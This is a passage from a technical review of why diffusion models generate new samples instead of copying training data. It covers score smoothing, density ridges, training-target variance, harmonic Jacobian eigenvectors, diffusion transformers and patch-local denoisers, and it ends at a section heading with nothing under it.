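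The new samples also cluster near the training points. When the smoothing starts at σ = 0.2, about 0.14% of samples end in the middle half of the interval, between −0.5 and 0.5. When it starts at σ = 0.5, about 6% do. How evenly the samples fill the gap therefore depends on how early the smoothing starts as well as on its strength.

A sample stays in the gap only if the denoiser returns roughly its input, which requires a slope close to 1. The slope of Chen's denoiser, 1/(1 − κσ), approaches 1 as the noise vanishes. A fixed amount of smoothing does not work as well. If the slope stays at 1.25, the sample at 0.4 drifts outward, leaves the middle range at σ = 0.0125 and ends at 1. If the slope stays below 1, every sample in the middle range shrinks toward the midpoint.

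### Why a network might learn the smoother function

Chen trained small ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay to fit the exact score at a single noise level. A ReLU outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The learned functions closely matched the three-piece formula, and stronger weight decay made them smoother.

Chen explains the match with a theorem by Savarese and colleagues (2019). For networks of this kind with a single input, penalising the size of the weights is essentially equivalent to penalising ∫|f″(y)| dy, the total change in the slope of the learned function f. At σ = 0.2, the slope of the exact denoiser rises from 0 to 25 and falls back to 0, a total change of 50. For the smoothed denoiser with κ = 1, the total is 2.5. The smoothed function therefore has a much smaller penalty. Its training error is only slightly higher, because it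 differs noticeably from the exact denoiser only for noisy examples that lie more than κ standard deviations from their original training point, on the side facing the gap.

Chen then looks for the function with the least total change of slope among all those whose training error, suitably scaled, stays below a small number ε. At every sufficiently low noise level, the three-piece function's total change of slope is within a factor of 1 + 8√ε of the minimum. The proof requires ε below 0.015, which means κ above about 1.9, so the theorem does not cover the κ = 1 example. When κ is that large, fewer than 3% of samples end between the training points. The theorem is also about the best function under a penalty, and it does not show that gradient descent finds that function.

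In experiments on curved data, Chen trained networks without weight decay, and they still learned smoothed scores. Chen suggests that gradient-based training itself favours functions whose slope changes little. Other researchers have proved this for some networks with classification losses, but not for the loss that diffusion models use. The smoothness may also arise because training stops before the network has fitted the abrupt changes in the score.

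### Along the data and toward the data

Smoothing the denoiser could produce new samples that don't resemble the data. Chen shows why this does not happen when the training points lie on a line in a high-dimensional space. In every direction perpendicular to the line, all training points have the same coordinate, say zero. The exact denoiser therefore always returns zero in those directions, however it weights the training points. Because this output is constant, smoothing doesn't change it.

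The sampling equation then separates into one part for a sample's distance from the line and another for its position along the line. The distance shrinks in proportion to σ and reaches zero, exactly as it does without smoothing. The position follows the two-point solution and can stop between training points. Chen proves this for any number of equally spaced points on a line. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), a plain-language account, compares smoothing to a brake that slows samples' movement along the data but not toward it.

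Simpler ways of keeping the sampler from reaching the training points lack this property. Stopping the exact sampler at a small noise level gives training examples with Gaussian noise in all d directions. Methods that limit the overall size of the score also tend to weaken the pull toward the line, so their samples stay spread over all d dimensions.

In a test with four training points on a line in the plane, Chen started three samplers from the same noisy data at σ ≈ 0.14. The first used the exact score, the second used the smoothed formula, and the third used a score learned by a network. All three collapsed onto the line at similar rates. The exact sampler also collapsed onto the four training points, while the other two left samples between them. The network's samples developed much like the formula's.

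Networks trained on points spaced evenly around a circle generated samples on nearly straight segments between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. For a circle of radius 1, the middle of each segment lies 0.08 inside the circle with eight training points and 0.02 with sixteen, so the error falls quickly as the data become denser. Chen saw similar gap-filling for two-dimensional curved surfaces in spaces of up to 20 dimensions.

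Neighbouring images in a training set of photographs are much farther apart than the points in any of these examples. Chen's proofs cover equally spaced points on a line, and the experiments use networks with two or three layers. The paper also cites work by Zeno and colleagues on training points at right angles to each other, where the simplest networks can generate points near the boundary of a box that the training points define. So even for small networks, the shape that fills the gap depends on how the data are arranged.

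### Smoothing a score and smoothing a density

Statisticians have long filled gaps between data points by smoothing. A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on each training example and averages the bumps. This method works badly in high dimensions because each bump extends in every direction. With a width of s = 0.1 per coordinate, a sample in 3,072 dimensions lies about 5.5 from its training example, and almost all of that displacement is away from the data. A diffusion model would do no better if smoothing its score had the same effect.

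Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, show that it does not. The score is the gradient of the log-density, so averaging the score over nearby points amounts to averaging the log-density, provided the averaging weights are the same everywhere. Suppose the training points lie on a line, let u be the position of y along the line and h its distance from the line in one perpendicular direction. Then

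log p_σ(y) = g(u) − h²/2σ² + constant,

where only g depends on the training points. The other perpendicular directions contribute similar terms. Now shift y by a random amount with mean zero and average. The average of (h + ξ)² is h² plus the variance of ξ, so the perpendicular term changes only by a constant, which has no effect on the score. All the smoothing happens in g, along the line. Farghly and colleagues prove this for data on any flat subspace and for any averaging weights with mean zero that are the same everywhere.

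On a curved surface the result holds only approximately. Farghly and colleagues compare the smoothed distribution with an ideal one in which the smoothing follows the surface, and bound the difference between them. With enough data, the bound is proportional to

(K/τ)(d* + 1),

where d* is the dimension of the surface and K is the typical amount by which the smoothing changes a point's distance from it. The reach τ measures how gently the surface curves. It is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface, and for a sphere it equals the radius.

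For Gaussian smoothing of width s, K is about s√(d − d*), or roughly 55s for small colour images on a surface of low dimension. The proof also requires that smoothing change a point's distance from the surface by at most τ/96. Filling the gap between two distant photographs needs wide smoothing, so the theorem's guarantee applies where the data are dense or the surface is nearly flat, but not where the training images are sparse.

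The experiments show the same limits. Farghly and colleagues took 100 handwritten 4s from the MNIST dataset and converted each into a code of 32 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Smoothing the score of these codes produced new images that still looked like 4s. A kernel density estimate had to move much further from the set of 4s to produce equally new images, and the quality of its images quickly deteriorated.

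Without the autoencoder, the advantage almost disappeared. One experiment used 16 training images, each 64 by 64 pixels, from a set in which a bright spot moves around a circle. Gaussian smoothing of the score kept samples only slightly closer to the true set than density smoothing did. Smoothing along the true curve worked much better, but it requires knowing that curve in advance. Narrower spots make the set of images curve more sharply, and samples strayed further from it. On MNIST pixels, moderate Gaussian smoothing improved the image-quality score, but too much made the images blurry.

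The form of smoothing also determines what fills the gaps. For training points on a wavy circle, narrow smoothing reproduced the waves, wider smoothing gave a plain circle, and still wider smoothing collapsed all samples to the centre. Smoothing in other directions joined the same points into quite different shapes. Farghly and colleagues conclude that smoothing the exact score may not be enough for real images, whose manifolds curve sharply, and that the architecture's biases probably contribute too.

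### Samplers that smooth on purpose

If smoothness is what matters, a sampler should be able to generate new examples without a neural network. Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023) built such a sampler in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*. At each step, it adds M small random shifts to y, evaluates the exact denoiser at each shifted point and averages the results. At low noise the exact denoiser returns the nearest training example, so the average is the mean of M training examples, possibly with repeats. They prove that, with small enough steps, every sample converges to such a mean. Groups of examples that lie close together receive the most weight.

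Smoothing helps more when averages of training examples resemble the data. On a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern with 500 training points, moderate smoothing brought the samples closer to the true distribution, but strong smoothing put samples in the squares that should be empty. On photographs of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels, where d = 49,152, the sampler ran on a laptop without a graphics processor. Its kernel inception distance (a metric related to the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better) was 0.011, against 0.022 for a diffusion network trained for more than five hours. The sampler's images had softer details, but averaging still produced butterflies because the butterflies in this dataset are well aligned.

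Photographs of faces are less well aligned, and their pixel averages usually do not look like faces. Scarvelis and colleagues therefore averaged compressed codes of the CelebA portraits and discarded any sample identical to a training code. By the same measure, the results were 15% better than a variational autoencoder's but worse than those of the best diffusion networks. The researchers conclude that a preference for averages is unsuitable on its own for sparse data in high dimensions. A trained network must therefore do something more specific than averaging neighbouring images.

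Three papers from 2026 continue this work:

- *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) applies the smoothed exact score to imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recorded demonstrations. The method needs no training, but the dataset must be available whenever the program runs.
- *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) develops another sampler without a trained network, and cautions that score smoothing adapts to the shape of the data only under suitable assumptions and smoothing widths.
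- *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* keeps the network but changes what it learns.

The last of these papers attributes the problem to the weights that the exact optimum gives to training images. When two inputs lie very close together on opposite sides of the boundary between two training images, one step of the exact sampler can send them toward different images. The step can therefore multiply the distance between the inputs by an arbitrarily large factor. The paper argues that networks keep this factor bounded because they implicitly spread the weight over several nearby images.

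One of its two remedies raises the temperature T of the weights, replacing exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) with exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2Tσ²), and uses a higher T at lower noise. If T is raised too little, samples still collapse onto training images, only later, and if it is raised too much, distant images make the samples less realistic.

The other remedy is to train the network without giving it the noise level. Each training image then receives the weight of whichever noise level best explains its distance from y. If two images are at distances r₁ and r₂ from y, the ratio of the first image's weight to the second's becomes (r₂/r₁)^(d−2). In 3,072 dimensions, an image only 1% further away has about 10^13 times less weight, so this change alone can delay collapse but hardly prevent it. The paper reports that both remedies reduce copying and maintain image quality.

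### Where the samples go

Smoothing the score explains why samples can stop away from the training points, but where they stop depends on the kind of error the network makes. *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (He, Qiu and Tao, 2026) analyses this without assuming any particular form of smoothing. It describes the training data through ridges of the noisy density. A point lies on a ridge if the density has a local maximum there in every direction except along the ridge, as on the crest of a hill. For two training points, the ridge is the straight line through them. For three training points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the ridge is visibly bent, and the samples in the paper's experiment followed the bend.

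He and colleagues split the network's error into a part across the ridge and a part along it. They prove that samples first come near the ridge with high probability. After that, the error across the ridge limits how far from it the samples end, and the error along the ridge limits how far they end from the nearest training point. A network that is accurate across the ridge but inaccurate along it therefore generates new examples that stay close to the structure of the data, whereas the opposite error would move samples off the ridge without filling the gaps between training points.

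They tested this on two training points at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), using networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer. All three versions of the training loss produced samples close to the horizontal axis. The samples were concentrated near the two training points when the loss gave low noise levels the most weight, and spread between the points when it gave low noise levels the least. They also calculated that the error due to the network's limited width in this example lies entirely along the ridge and shrinks as the network gets wider, which is consistent with the finding of Gu and colleagues that wider networks copy larger training sets.

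The higher-dimensional test used images of the digits 4 and 8, which an autoencoder had again reduced to 32 numbers each. Over 200 sampling runs, the average distance to the ridge fell for most of the process and then levelled off. Movement along the ridge toward training points was slower and stopped only near the end, so the samples had little time to reach them. But the ridge is a property of the training set, not of the underlying distribution, and a sample on the ridge between a 4 and an 8 might look like neither digit. He and colleagues' results therefore do not show whether the samples in the gaps are correct.

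### Whether the noise in the training target does the work

Chen attributes the smoothing to the network and its training, but Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization Through Variance* that an important part of it comes from the training objective. For each noisy y, the network's target is the clean example that produced y, which equals the exact optimum only on average.

With training points at −1 and +1, a noisy input y near 0 has the target x = +1 about half the time and x = −1 otherwise. The variance of this target is 1 − tanh²(y/σ²), which is 1 at the midpoint and almost zero near the training points. For a network that learns the score, the target is (x − y)/σ², so its variance at the midpoint is 1/σ⁴, or 625 at σ = 0.2. The variance of the score target is therefore largest at low noise levels and between training examples.

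A network trained on a finite number of such targets learns a score with random errors, and in the models that Vastola analyses these errors average to zero over all possible training runs. They still change the average result of sampling, because each generated example depends nonlinearly on the score. Vastola shows that a typical trained model behaves like the exact sampler with additional random noise, which is larger where the target noise is larger. For models that are linear in a set of F features and fitted to P noisy training samples, the strength of the additional noise is proportional to F/P. If a finite training set is the only data and the errors average to zero, this noise is the model's only source of new examples.

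With only one training example, there is no target noise and the mechanism produces no new samples. If the data lie on a surface, the target noise is mainly along the surface. Isolated examples get little target noise, which fits the finding that models copy outliers more readily.

Vastola describes gap-filling as frequent but not certain. Additional noise can also drive samples out of a gap faster and reduce the probability there. With four training points at the corners of a square, the average model filled in either the sides or a cross through the middle, depending on the model's features and the square's orientation. Vastola's analysis does not cover U-Nets, conditional models or networks whose features change during training.

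Bertrand and colleagues tested whether noise in the training target is a main cause of good new images by removing most of that noise. If it were a main cause, the images should have become worse. Computing the exact flow-matching target from the whole training set at every step takes too much computation, so they averaged over 128, 256 or 1,000 training examples, always including the one that had produced the noisy input so that the target stayed correct on average. On CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels, the Fréchet inception distance was no worse with the cleaner target, and it improved slightly as the number of examples in the average grew. This held whether the generated images were compared with training images or unseen ones.

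The test could fail to detect that a model had moved closer to its training images, because that need not worsen its Fréchet inception distance. But models trained on all of CIFAR-10 seldom copy, and it would be surprising if the cleaner target had made them copy much more often and left the scores so similar.

Dimension explains much of the disagreement. The target is noisy only where several training examples could plausibly have produced the same y. For two-dimensional data, such overlap lasts until late in the process, so target noise affects most of what the network learns. For CIFAR-10, it lasts only down to about σ = 4, and below that level the noisy and exact targets are practically the same at every training input. Target noise would still be large between training images at lower noise levels, but the noisy training images never fall there.

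The two-point example also applies to images if noise is measured relative to the distance between points. With a pixel standard deviation of 0.5, two typical CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart, so half the distance between them is about 20. A noise level of 4 is a fifth of that, like σ = 0.2 for points at −1 and +1. Smoothing therefore has to act early in sampling for images, whereas in low dimensions it matters only at the end.

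Another experiment by Bertrand and colleagues confirms that the early stage is decisive. They followed the exact velocity from pure noise down to a chosen noise level, then let the trained network finish. When the network took over at σ = 4, its images were as far from the training set as those it generated from pure noise on its own. When it took over at σ = 1.5, they were nearly identical to the training images the exact solution would have produced. To generate new images, the network therefore has to depart from the exact solution between these two levels, while the image is still mostly noise.

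That range is close to one where the network fits the exact solution poorly. Bertrand and colleagues trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared its velocity with the exact velocity. With 10 images the two nearly agreed. As the set grew, the network's error increased most near the end of the process, where the exact velocity becomes infinitely steep, and around σ ≈ 6, where the exact solution begins to converge on a single image. They attribute new images mainly to the network's limited capacity. The smoothing view predicts this kind of error, but functions other than uniform smoothing would also produce it, and Bertrand and colleagues leave open what function the network learns away from the paths of the exact solution.

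## The view that networks denoise in patterns suited to images

Smoothing alone does not explain how diffusion models generate sharp new photographs, because averages of training photographs rarely look like photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose that convolutional denoisers favour a family of functions that happens to suit photographs. On their account, the network breaks each noisy image into wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in that image, keeps the few that make up most of the picture, and suppresses the rest.

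### Reading the patterns from the Jacobian

The evidence comes from the denoiser's derivatives. The Jacobian of D at a noisy image y is a d × d matrix whose entry (i, j) is the rate at which output pixel i changes with input pixel j. An 80 by 80 greyscale image has d = 6,400, so the Jacobian has about 41 million entries.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. For a denoiser, each eigenvector e_k is an image. Adding a little of the pattern e_k to the noisy input adds λ_k times as much of it to the output, so the denoiser removes the pattern if λ_k is near 0 and keeps it if λ_k is near 1.

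Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed all additive constants from their networks. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and around almost any y the network is exactly linear. If the Jacobian is also symmetric, which is approximately true of trained denoisers, the whole output can be written in terms of the eigenvectors:

D(y) = Σ_k λ_k ⟨y, e_k⟩ e_k,

where ⟨y, e_k⟩ is the amount of pattern k in y. The network measures how much of each pattern the noisy image contains, multiplies each amount by a shrinkage factor λ_k, and adds the results. Both the patterns and the factors depend on y, so the network in effect chooses a new basis for every image.

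For the best possible denoiser D*, differentiating the identity between score and denoiser gives

∇D*(y) = Cov[x | y] / σ².

The eigenvectors of D* are therefore the directions in which the clean image is uncertain once y is known. For example, with training points at −1 and +1, the variance of x given y is 1 − tanh²(y/σ²). Dividing this variance by σ² gives the slope of the exact optimal denoiser, tanh(y/σ²).

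The same identity shows why a good denoiser keeps few directions. The error of D* equals σ² times the average sum of its eigenvalues, so a small error requires most eigenvalues to be close to zero. For any other denoiser, a formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives

MSE(D, σ) = E[2σ² Σ_k λ_k + ‖y − D(y)‖² − σ²d].

Each pattern that the denoiser keeps raises the sum of eigenvalues, and each part of the image that it removes raises ‖y − D(y)‖². A denoiser that returns y unchanged has λ = 1 in all d directions and keeps all of the noise, for an error of σ²d, while one that always returns zero loses the whole image.

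The eigenvalues also matter for generating new images. In the two-point example, a sample could stop between the training points only where the denoiser's slope was close to 1. By the same reasoning, the directions in which a network can produce something new are those with eigenvalues near 1, and the eigenvectors show what those directions look like.

### Why a few large coefficients help

Suppose for now that the basis is fixed, and that a clean image contains an amount c of some pattern. Noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the noisy amount by λ leaves an average squared error of

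(1 − λ)²c² + λ²σ²,

which is smallest at λ = c²/(c² + σ²). At σ = 0.1, the noise in each pattern has an average square of 0.01, and shrinkage has the following effect.

| Amount c in the clean image | Best shrinkage factor | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The remaining error is always within a factor of two of the smaller of c² and σ². Summed over all patterns, the total error is therefore roughly

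M·σ² + ‖x − x_M‖²,

where M is the number of coefficients larger than the noise and x_M is the image rebuilt from those M alone. The first part is the noise that comes through with the patterns the denoiser keeps, and the second is the energy it leaves out.

Suppose an image of 6,400 pixels has a total energy ‖x‖² of 640, again with σ = 0.1. If the energy is spread evenly over all 6,400 coefficients, each c² is 0.1, ten times the noise variance of 0.01. The denoiser has to keep them all, and the error is about 6,400 × 0.01 = 64. If 100 coefficients hold 99.9% of the energy, the denoiser can keep only those, and the error is about 100 × 0.01 + 0.64 = 1.64, where 0.64 is the energy in the discarded coefficients.

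Sparse coefficients also reduce the amount of training data needed. Suppose the coefficients are Gaussian and one known basis serves every image. The best factor for each pattern then depends only on the average of c² across images, which 200 training images give to within about 10%. The learner needs these averages for only 100 patterns and can discard the rest with little added error. Without a known basis, it has to estimate how each pixel varies with every other, which takes about 20 million numbers, and the 200 images don't vary at all in at least 6,200 directions.

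Choosing a basis separately for each image can give even sparser coefficients, but the choice must be restricted. The sparsest basis for a clean image x has x itself, rescaled, as its first pattern, so that M = 1. The denoiser receives only y, however, and a basis with y as its first pattern would keep all of the noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues cite theorems showing that this problem is avoided when the bases are assembled from a limited list of patterns, whose length grows no faster than a power of d. As the noise decreases, the error from using the basis that best fits y then falls as quickly as if the basis had been chosen using x. The list must be short enough to choose from reliably and must also contain patterns that suit the images. On this view, the network's inductive bias supplies such a list.

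### Geometry-adaptive harmonic bases

Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of a U-Net trained on 100,000 faces, at a test face with noise of σ = 0.15. The leading eigenvectors were oscillating patterns that ran along the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions, and the oscillations became finer as the eigenvalues fell. They called these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis because they oscillate at rising frequencies and adapt to the shapes in each image. The coefficients of the clean face in this basis fell off quickly, so the basis gave a sparse description of it.

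Faces alone can't show that the network is biased toward these patterns. The best possible denoiser also has eigenvectors, which reflect how real faces vary. If faces vary by oscillations along contours, any good denoiser would have those oscillations as eigenvectors, whatever its biases. The researchers therefore trained networks on images for which they knew the best basis or the best achievable error.

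### Images with smooth regions and contours

The first test used synthetic images made of smoothly shaded regions separated by smooth curves, with a number α that sets how smooth both are. The best known basis for these images consists of bandlets, which are harmonic patterns that oscillate slowly along a contour and change sharply across it. In the best bandlet basis, the kth largest squared coefficient falls off as k^(−(α+1)).

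This determines how fast the error can shrink. As the noise level σ falls, the number of coefficients above the noise grows as σ^(−2/(α+1)), so both parts of the error formula are proportional to σ^(2α/(α+1)). At low noise, a plot of output quality against input quality, both in decibels, is therefore a line with slope α/(α+1). Halving the noise level divides the error by about 2.5 at α = 2 and by about 3.0 at α = 4.

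The slopes of networks trained on 100,000 such images closely matched the theoretical optimum across the values of α tested, both for the U-Net at 80 by 80 pixels and for a plain convolutional network at 40 by 40. The eigenvectors were oscillations inside the regions and along the boundary between them. When the researchers varied the smoothness of the contours separately from that of the background, smoother contours gave patterns that spread further along the boundary.

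Older methods do much worse on these images. A standard one computes the wavelet coefficients of an image, which measure local changes at several scales, and sets the small ones to zero. Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat (2025) explain in *Beyond sparse denoising in frames* that this method's error falls only about as fast as σ, however smooth the contours are. They add that no fixed set of patterns gives the best rate when α is unknown and the contours can have corners.

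A network can match the best slope without matching the best error, because the theory doesn't specify constant factors. For example, a network with twice the optimal error at every noise level would have the same slope. The result also can't distinguish a preference for harmonic patterns from ordinary successful learning, since a good learner should find harmonic patterns in these images.

### Disks

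A better test of preference uses images for which extra harmonic patterns increase the denoising error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated 100,000 images of a single disk, varying its horizontal and vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. These images form a five-dimensional curved surface in a 6,400-dimensional space. When the noise is small compared with the curvature of the surface, the best denoiser projects the noisy image onto the five directions in which a disk image can change. It has five eigenvalues near 1 and the rest near 0, and its error is 5σ².

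The trained U-Net found the five correct directions, but it also kept other patterns that oscillated along the edge of the disk and across the background, which let more noise through. A denoiser that fully kept five unnecessary directions would have twice the best possible error. The network also kept more patterns as the noise fell, so its error shrank more slowly than σ².

Two simpler datasets gave similar results with the plain convolutional network. One contained a single face at varying brightness, for which the best denoiser keeps only one direction. The other contained sine waves of one frequency with varying phase and strength, for which the best denoiser keeps two. In both cases the network also kept harmonic patterns that the best denoiser would remove.

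These are the strongest results for the claim, because the unwanted patterns cannot come from the way the images vary. They also show that the networks' preference for oscillations along contours is useful only when the data vary in that way. A network with a perfect preference for low-dimensional data would have learned the disks better.

### Faces with permuted pixels

The researchers then applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to 100,000 faces, so that the data no longer suited the network. The best possible error is the same as for ordinary faces, because a denoiser could undo the rearrangement, remove the noise and rearrange the pixels again.

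The network's error was far higher on the rearranged faces than on ordinary ones, and it fell more slowly as the noise decreased. The network's eigenvalues also decayed more slowly, so it kept more noise. Convolutions combine neighbouring pixels, and after the rearrangement these usually come from different parts of the face.

Even so, putting the pixels of the eigenvectors back in their original order revealed oscillating patterns adapted to the face, though they were noisier and less well aligned with its features. Nothing built into a convolutional network would make it produce these patterns in rearranged images, so at least part of the harmonic structure must come from the faces. The test shows that the networks depend heavily on the arrangement of pixels, but many kinds of bias would produce this dependence, including a simple preference for local computation.

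### How much the tests establish

The experiments are good evidence that convolutional denoisers are biased towards functions that use patterns oscillating along contours. However, Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not formally define this class of functions, and they identify its members by looking at them. Without a definition, nobody can calculate how many examples a learner restricted to the class would need, which would explain why 100,000 faces are enough. The researchers also did not derive the patterns from the architecture. They presume that the oscillations come from convolutions, whose eigenvectors are sine waves, and that the adaptation to contours comes from the ReLU units.

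All of their networks were convolutional and had no additive constants. When a network has such constants, its Jacobian does not fully determine its output, so the eigenvectors describe only how the output responds to small changes in the input. The constants do not seem to affect the patterns much. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found similar oscillations in a standard U-Net for colour images once they displayed the colour channels separately. When trained on ten images, the same U-Net had a few eigenvalues far larger than the others, with eigenvectors that resembled the picture itself.

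The patterns also appear outside image denoising. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Neural Network Parameterizations in Geophysical Inversions* (2025) studies a network that reconstructs underground structure from surface measurements, and reports that the network's Jacobian contains harmonic patterns along the outline of a buried rock formation.

### Where the patterns come from

Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, fed noisy versions of one image to a U-Net with random weights and computed the directions in which its outputs varied most, averaged over a million random initialisations. The directions were oscillating patterns adapted to the input image, much like those in trained networks. Because the networks were untrained, this is direct evidence that the harmonic structure comes at least partly from the architecture.

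Their other experiments make the benefit less clear. They trained small U-Nets on very simple datasets, each varying along a single direction, and measured how well the networks reproduced each one. The networks did best on the directions in which their untrained outputs varied least, mostly fine oscillations, and worst on broad, slowly varying patterns, which hold most of the energy in photographs. Floros and colleagues then rotated real datasets, without losing information, so that their main variation lay along the directions the network learned best. This brought the generated distribution closer to the true one on handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10. Without the rotation, many of the generated digit images contained no digit.

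The architecture's bias towards harmonic patterns is therefore not simply a good match for images. But the networks were small, and the distance used to compare distributions may not reflect how good the images look. Floros and colleagues also call the harmonic description loose, because details such as how the network enlarges images changed the preferred directions.

Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat built a simplified model of a convolutional network that applies a wavelet transform, takes absolute values, and applies a second wavelet transform to the result. Their denoiser looks for an image in which some groups of these coefficients are small and others are large. In numerical experiments, it reached the best rate on images with smooth contours for every α up to 2. They conjecture that it attains this rate but do not prove it. If the conjecture holds, repeated filtering with a simple nonlinearity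 in between would be enough to adapt to contours, without a list of curved patterns.

In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, three members of the original team (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) later trained a U-Net on ImageNet and measured how many channels were active in each block. Activity became less sparse in the blocks that shrink the image and much sparser in the middle block and the blocks that enlarge it. They conclude that the first half of the network spreads the noisy image over many features, and that noise removal begins in the middle, where the network suppresses channels that carry mostly noise. Some of the 512 middle channels responded to most images, and others only to particular content such as dog faces or periodic lattices. This resembles shrinkage in a sparse basis, but the features are far more specific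 than oscillations along contours.

### Transformers

Diffusion transformers seem to lack the harmonic patterns. An and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer directly on pixels and repeated the Jacobian analysis. They found sparse, random-looking patterns whether they trained on ten images or 100,000. Floros and colleagues also found no harmonic structure in untrained transformers.

The transformer nevertheless generalised at least as well as a U-Net that needed the same computation per image. With 100,000 training images, each network's errors on training images and unseen images were almost equal. With 1,000 and 10,000, the gap between these errors was clearly smaller for the transformer. If transformers can generalise without geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, diffusion models don't need these bases to generalise. An and colleagues propose instead that transformers generalise because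 their attention layers learn to concentrate on nearby positions.

The comparison matched the two networks' computation but not their size. The U-Net had 110 million parameters, while a transformer with the stated dimensions has about 14 million. Larger networks copy larger training sets, so the difference at 1,000 and 10,000 images may be due more to size than to architecture. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* avoids comparing architectures because it is hard to do in a controlled way.

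The other concern is that An and colleagues describe the Jacobian they analysed as that of the network's noise estimate, (y − D)/σ, rather than that of the denoiser D. The two have the same eigenvectors but in the opposite order, because an eigenvalue λ of the denoiser's Jacobian becomes (1 − λ)/σ. The patterns that the denoiser keeps therefore have the smallest eigenvalues, and the thousands of directions that it discards have the largest. Those largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, which makes their individual eigenvectors almost arbitrary. The U-Net did show harmonic patterns under the same procedure, so the contrast between the architectures is probably real, but an analysis of the transformer's denoiser would settle it.

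Larger transformers also complicate the idea that a good denoiser keeps as little as possible. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three transformers that generate ImageNet pictures in an autoencoder's compressed code. The ten leading eigenvalues of the Jacobian were larger in the better generators, especially at high and medium noise, although the models' denoising errors were almost indistinguishable. Graikos and colleagues suggest that the smallest model returns similar images for all inputs near a given y, while better models respond to differences between those inputs.

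To test whether the eigenvalues matter, Graikos and colleagues added terms to the training loss of the smallest model. Strengthening the model's response along the leading directions improved the Fréchet inception distance from 59.8 to 54.4. Weakening its response to random perturbations improved the distance to 56.1, and doing both improved it to 52.4. So a good denoiser needs strong responses in the directions in which images vary and weak responses in other directions, as the formula Cov[x | y]/σ² implies.

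The size of the eigenvalues does not indicate whether a model has learned the right directions, because copying the training data also produces large eigenvalues. In the two-point example, the steep slope of the exact optimum at low noise drives every sample to a training point.

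## The view that seeing only small patches prevents copying

The denoiser that exactly minimizes training error weights each training image by its distance from the whole noisy image and applies that single weight to every pixel of the output. A network that computes each pixel from a small neighbourhood cannot do this. Kamb and Ganguli therefore derived exact formulas for the denoisers with the lowest training error among those that are local, translation equivariant, or both. A sampler that uses one of the local formulas generates new images without a neural network.

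### The best denoiser restricted to patches

Suppose the output at pixel q may depend only on Ω_q, a square patch of the noisy image with q at its centre. The training loss is a sum of squared errors over pixels, so one can solve for each pixel separately. The error at q is smallest when the denoiser outputs the average value of that pixel across the training images, weighted by how probable it is that each image produced the noisy patch:

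D(y, σ)[q] = Σ_i w_i(q) x_i[q], with w_i(q) proportional to exp(−‖y[Ω_q] − x_i[Ω_q]‖²/2σ²).

Here y[Ω_q] is the part of y inside the patch, and the weights at each pixel sum to one. The formula differs from the exact optimum only in measuring distance over the patch instead of the whole image, so each pixel has its own set of weights.

The feedback that ties a sample to one training image still operates, but separately in each neighbourhood. If the top left corner of the sample is slightly closer to one training image, that corner moves toward it. The bottom right corner has different weights and can move toward another image. The finished picture then combines parts of several training images and need not resemble any of them as a whole.

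Equivariance without locality does much less to prevent copying. Kamb and Ganguli prove that the best equivariant denoiser is the exact optimum for a dataset containing every shift of every training image, so sampling with it can generate only shifted copies. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, shifting turns 50,000 training images into about 51 million, which is still far too few to keep the exact optimum from concentrating on a single image.

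With both constraints, each output pixel is a weighted average of the centre pixels of every patch in every training image, wherever the patch lies. An eye from the left of one training image can therefore appear on the right of a generated image, which the purely local formula does not allow.

Most convolutional networks fall between these two cases because they pad the image border with zeros. A noisy pixel is almost never exactly zero, so zeros in a patch reveal how far it lies from the border. Kamb and Ganguli therefore adjust the formula to compare interior patches with all interior training patches, edge patches only with those at the same distance from that edge, and corner patches only with those at the same position, which the zeros fully determine.

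### Patch mosaics

The exact sampler ends at a training image. The local samplers end at images in which each pixel has the same value as the centre of the training patch closest to the patch around that pixel. Kamb and Ganguli prove this for every run that converges as the noise vanishes, and they call these images locally consistent patch mosaics.

Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels that wrap around at the image borders. The condition then requires every pixel to be black or white and to match the majority colour in its patch. An image with a single white pixel on a black background fails, because eight of the nine pixels in the white pixel's patch are black. An image with a white stripe two pixels wide on a black background passes, because at least six of the nine pixels in every patch match the colour of the centre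 pixel.

The exact optimum generates only the two training images. For images 32 pixels wide, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone satisfy the local condition. If the true distribution contains only plain images, all of these new patterns are errors. Locality guarantees new images here, but their fidelity depends on whether the recombined patches form images that belong to the true distribution.

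### Predicting individual images

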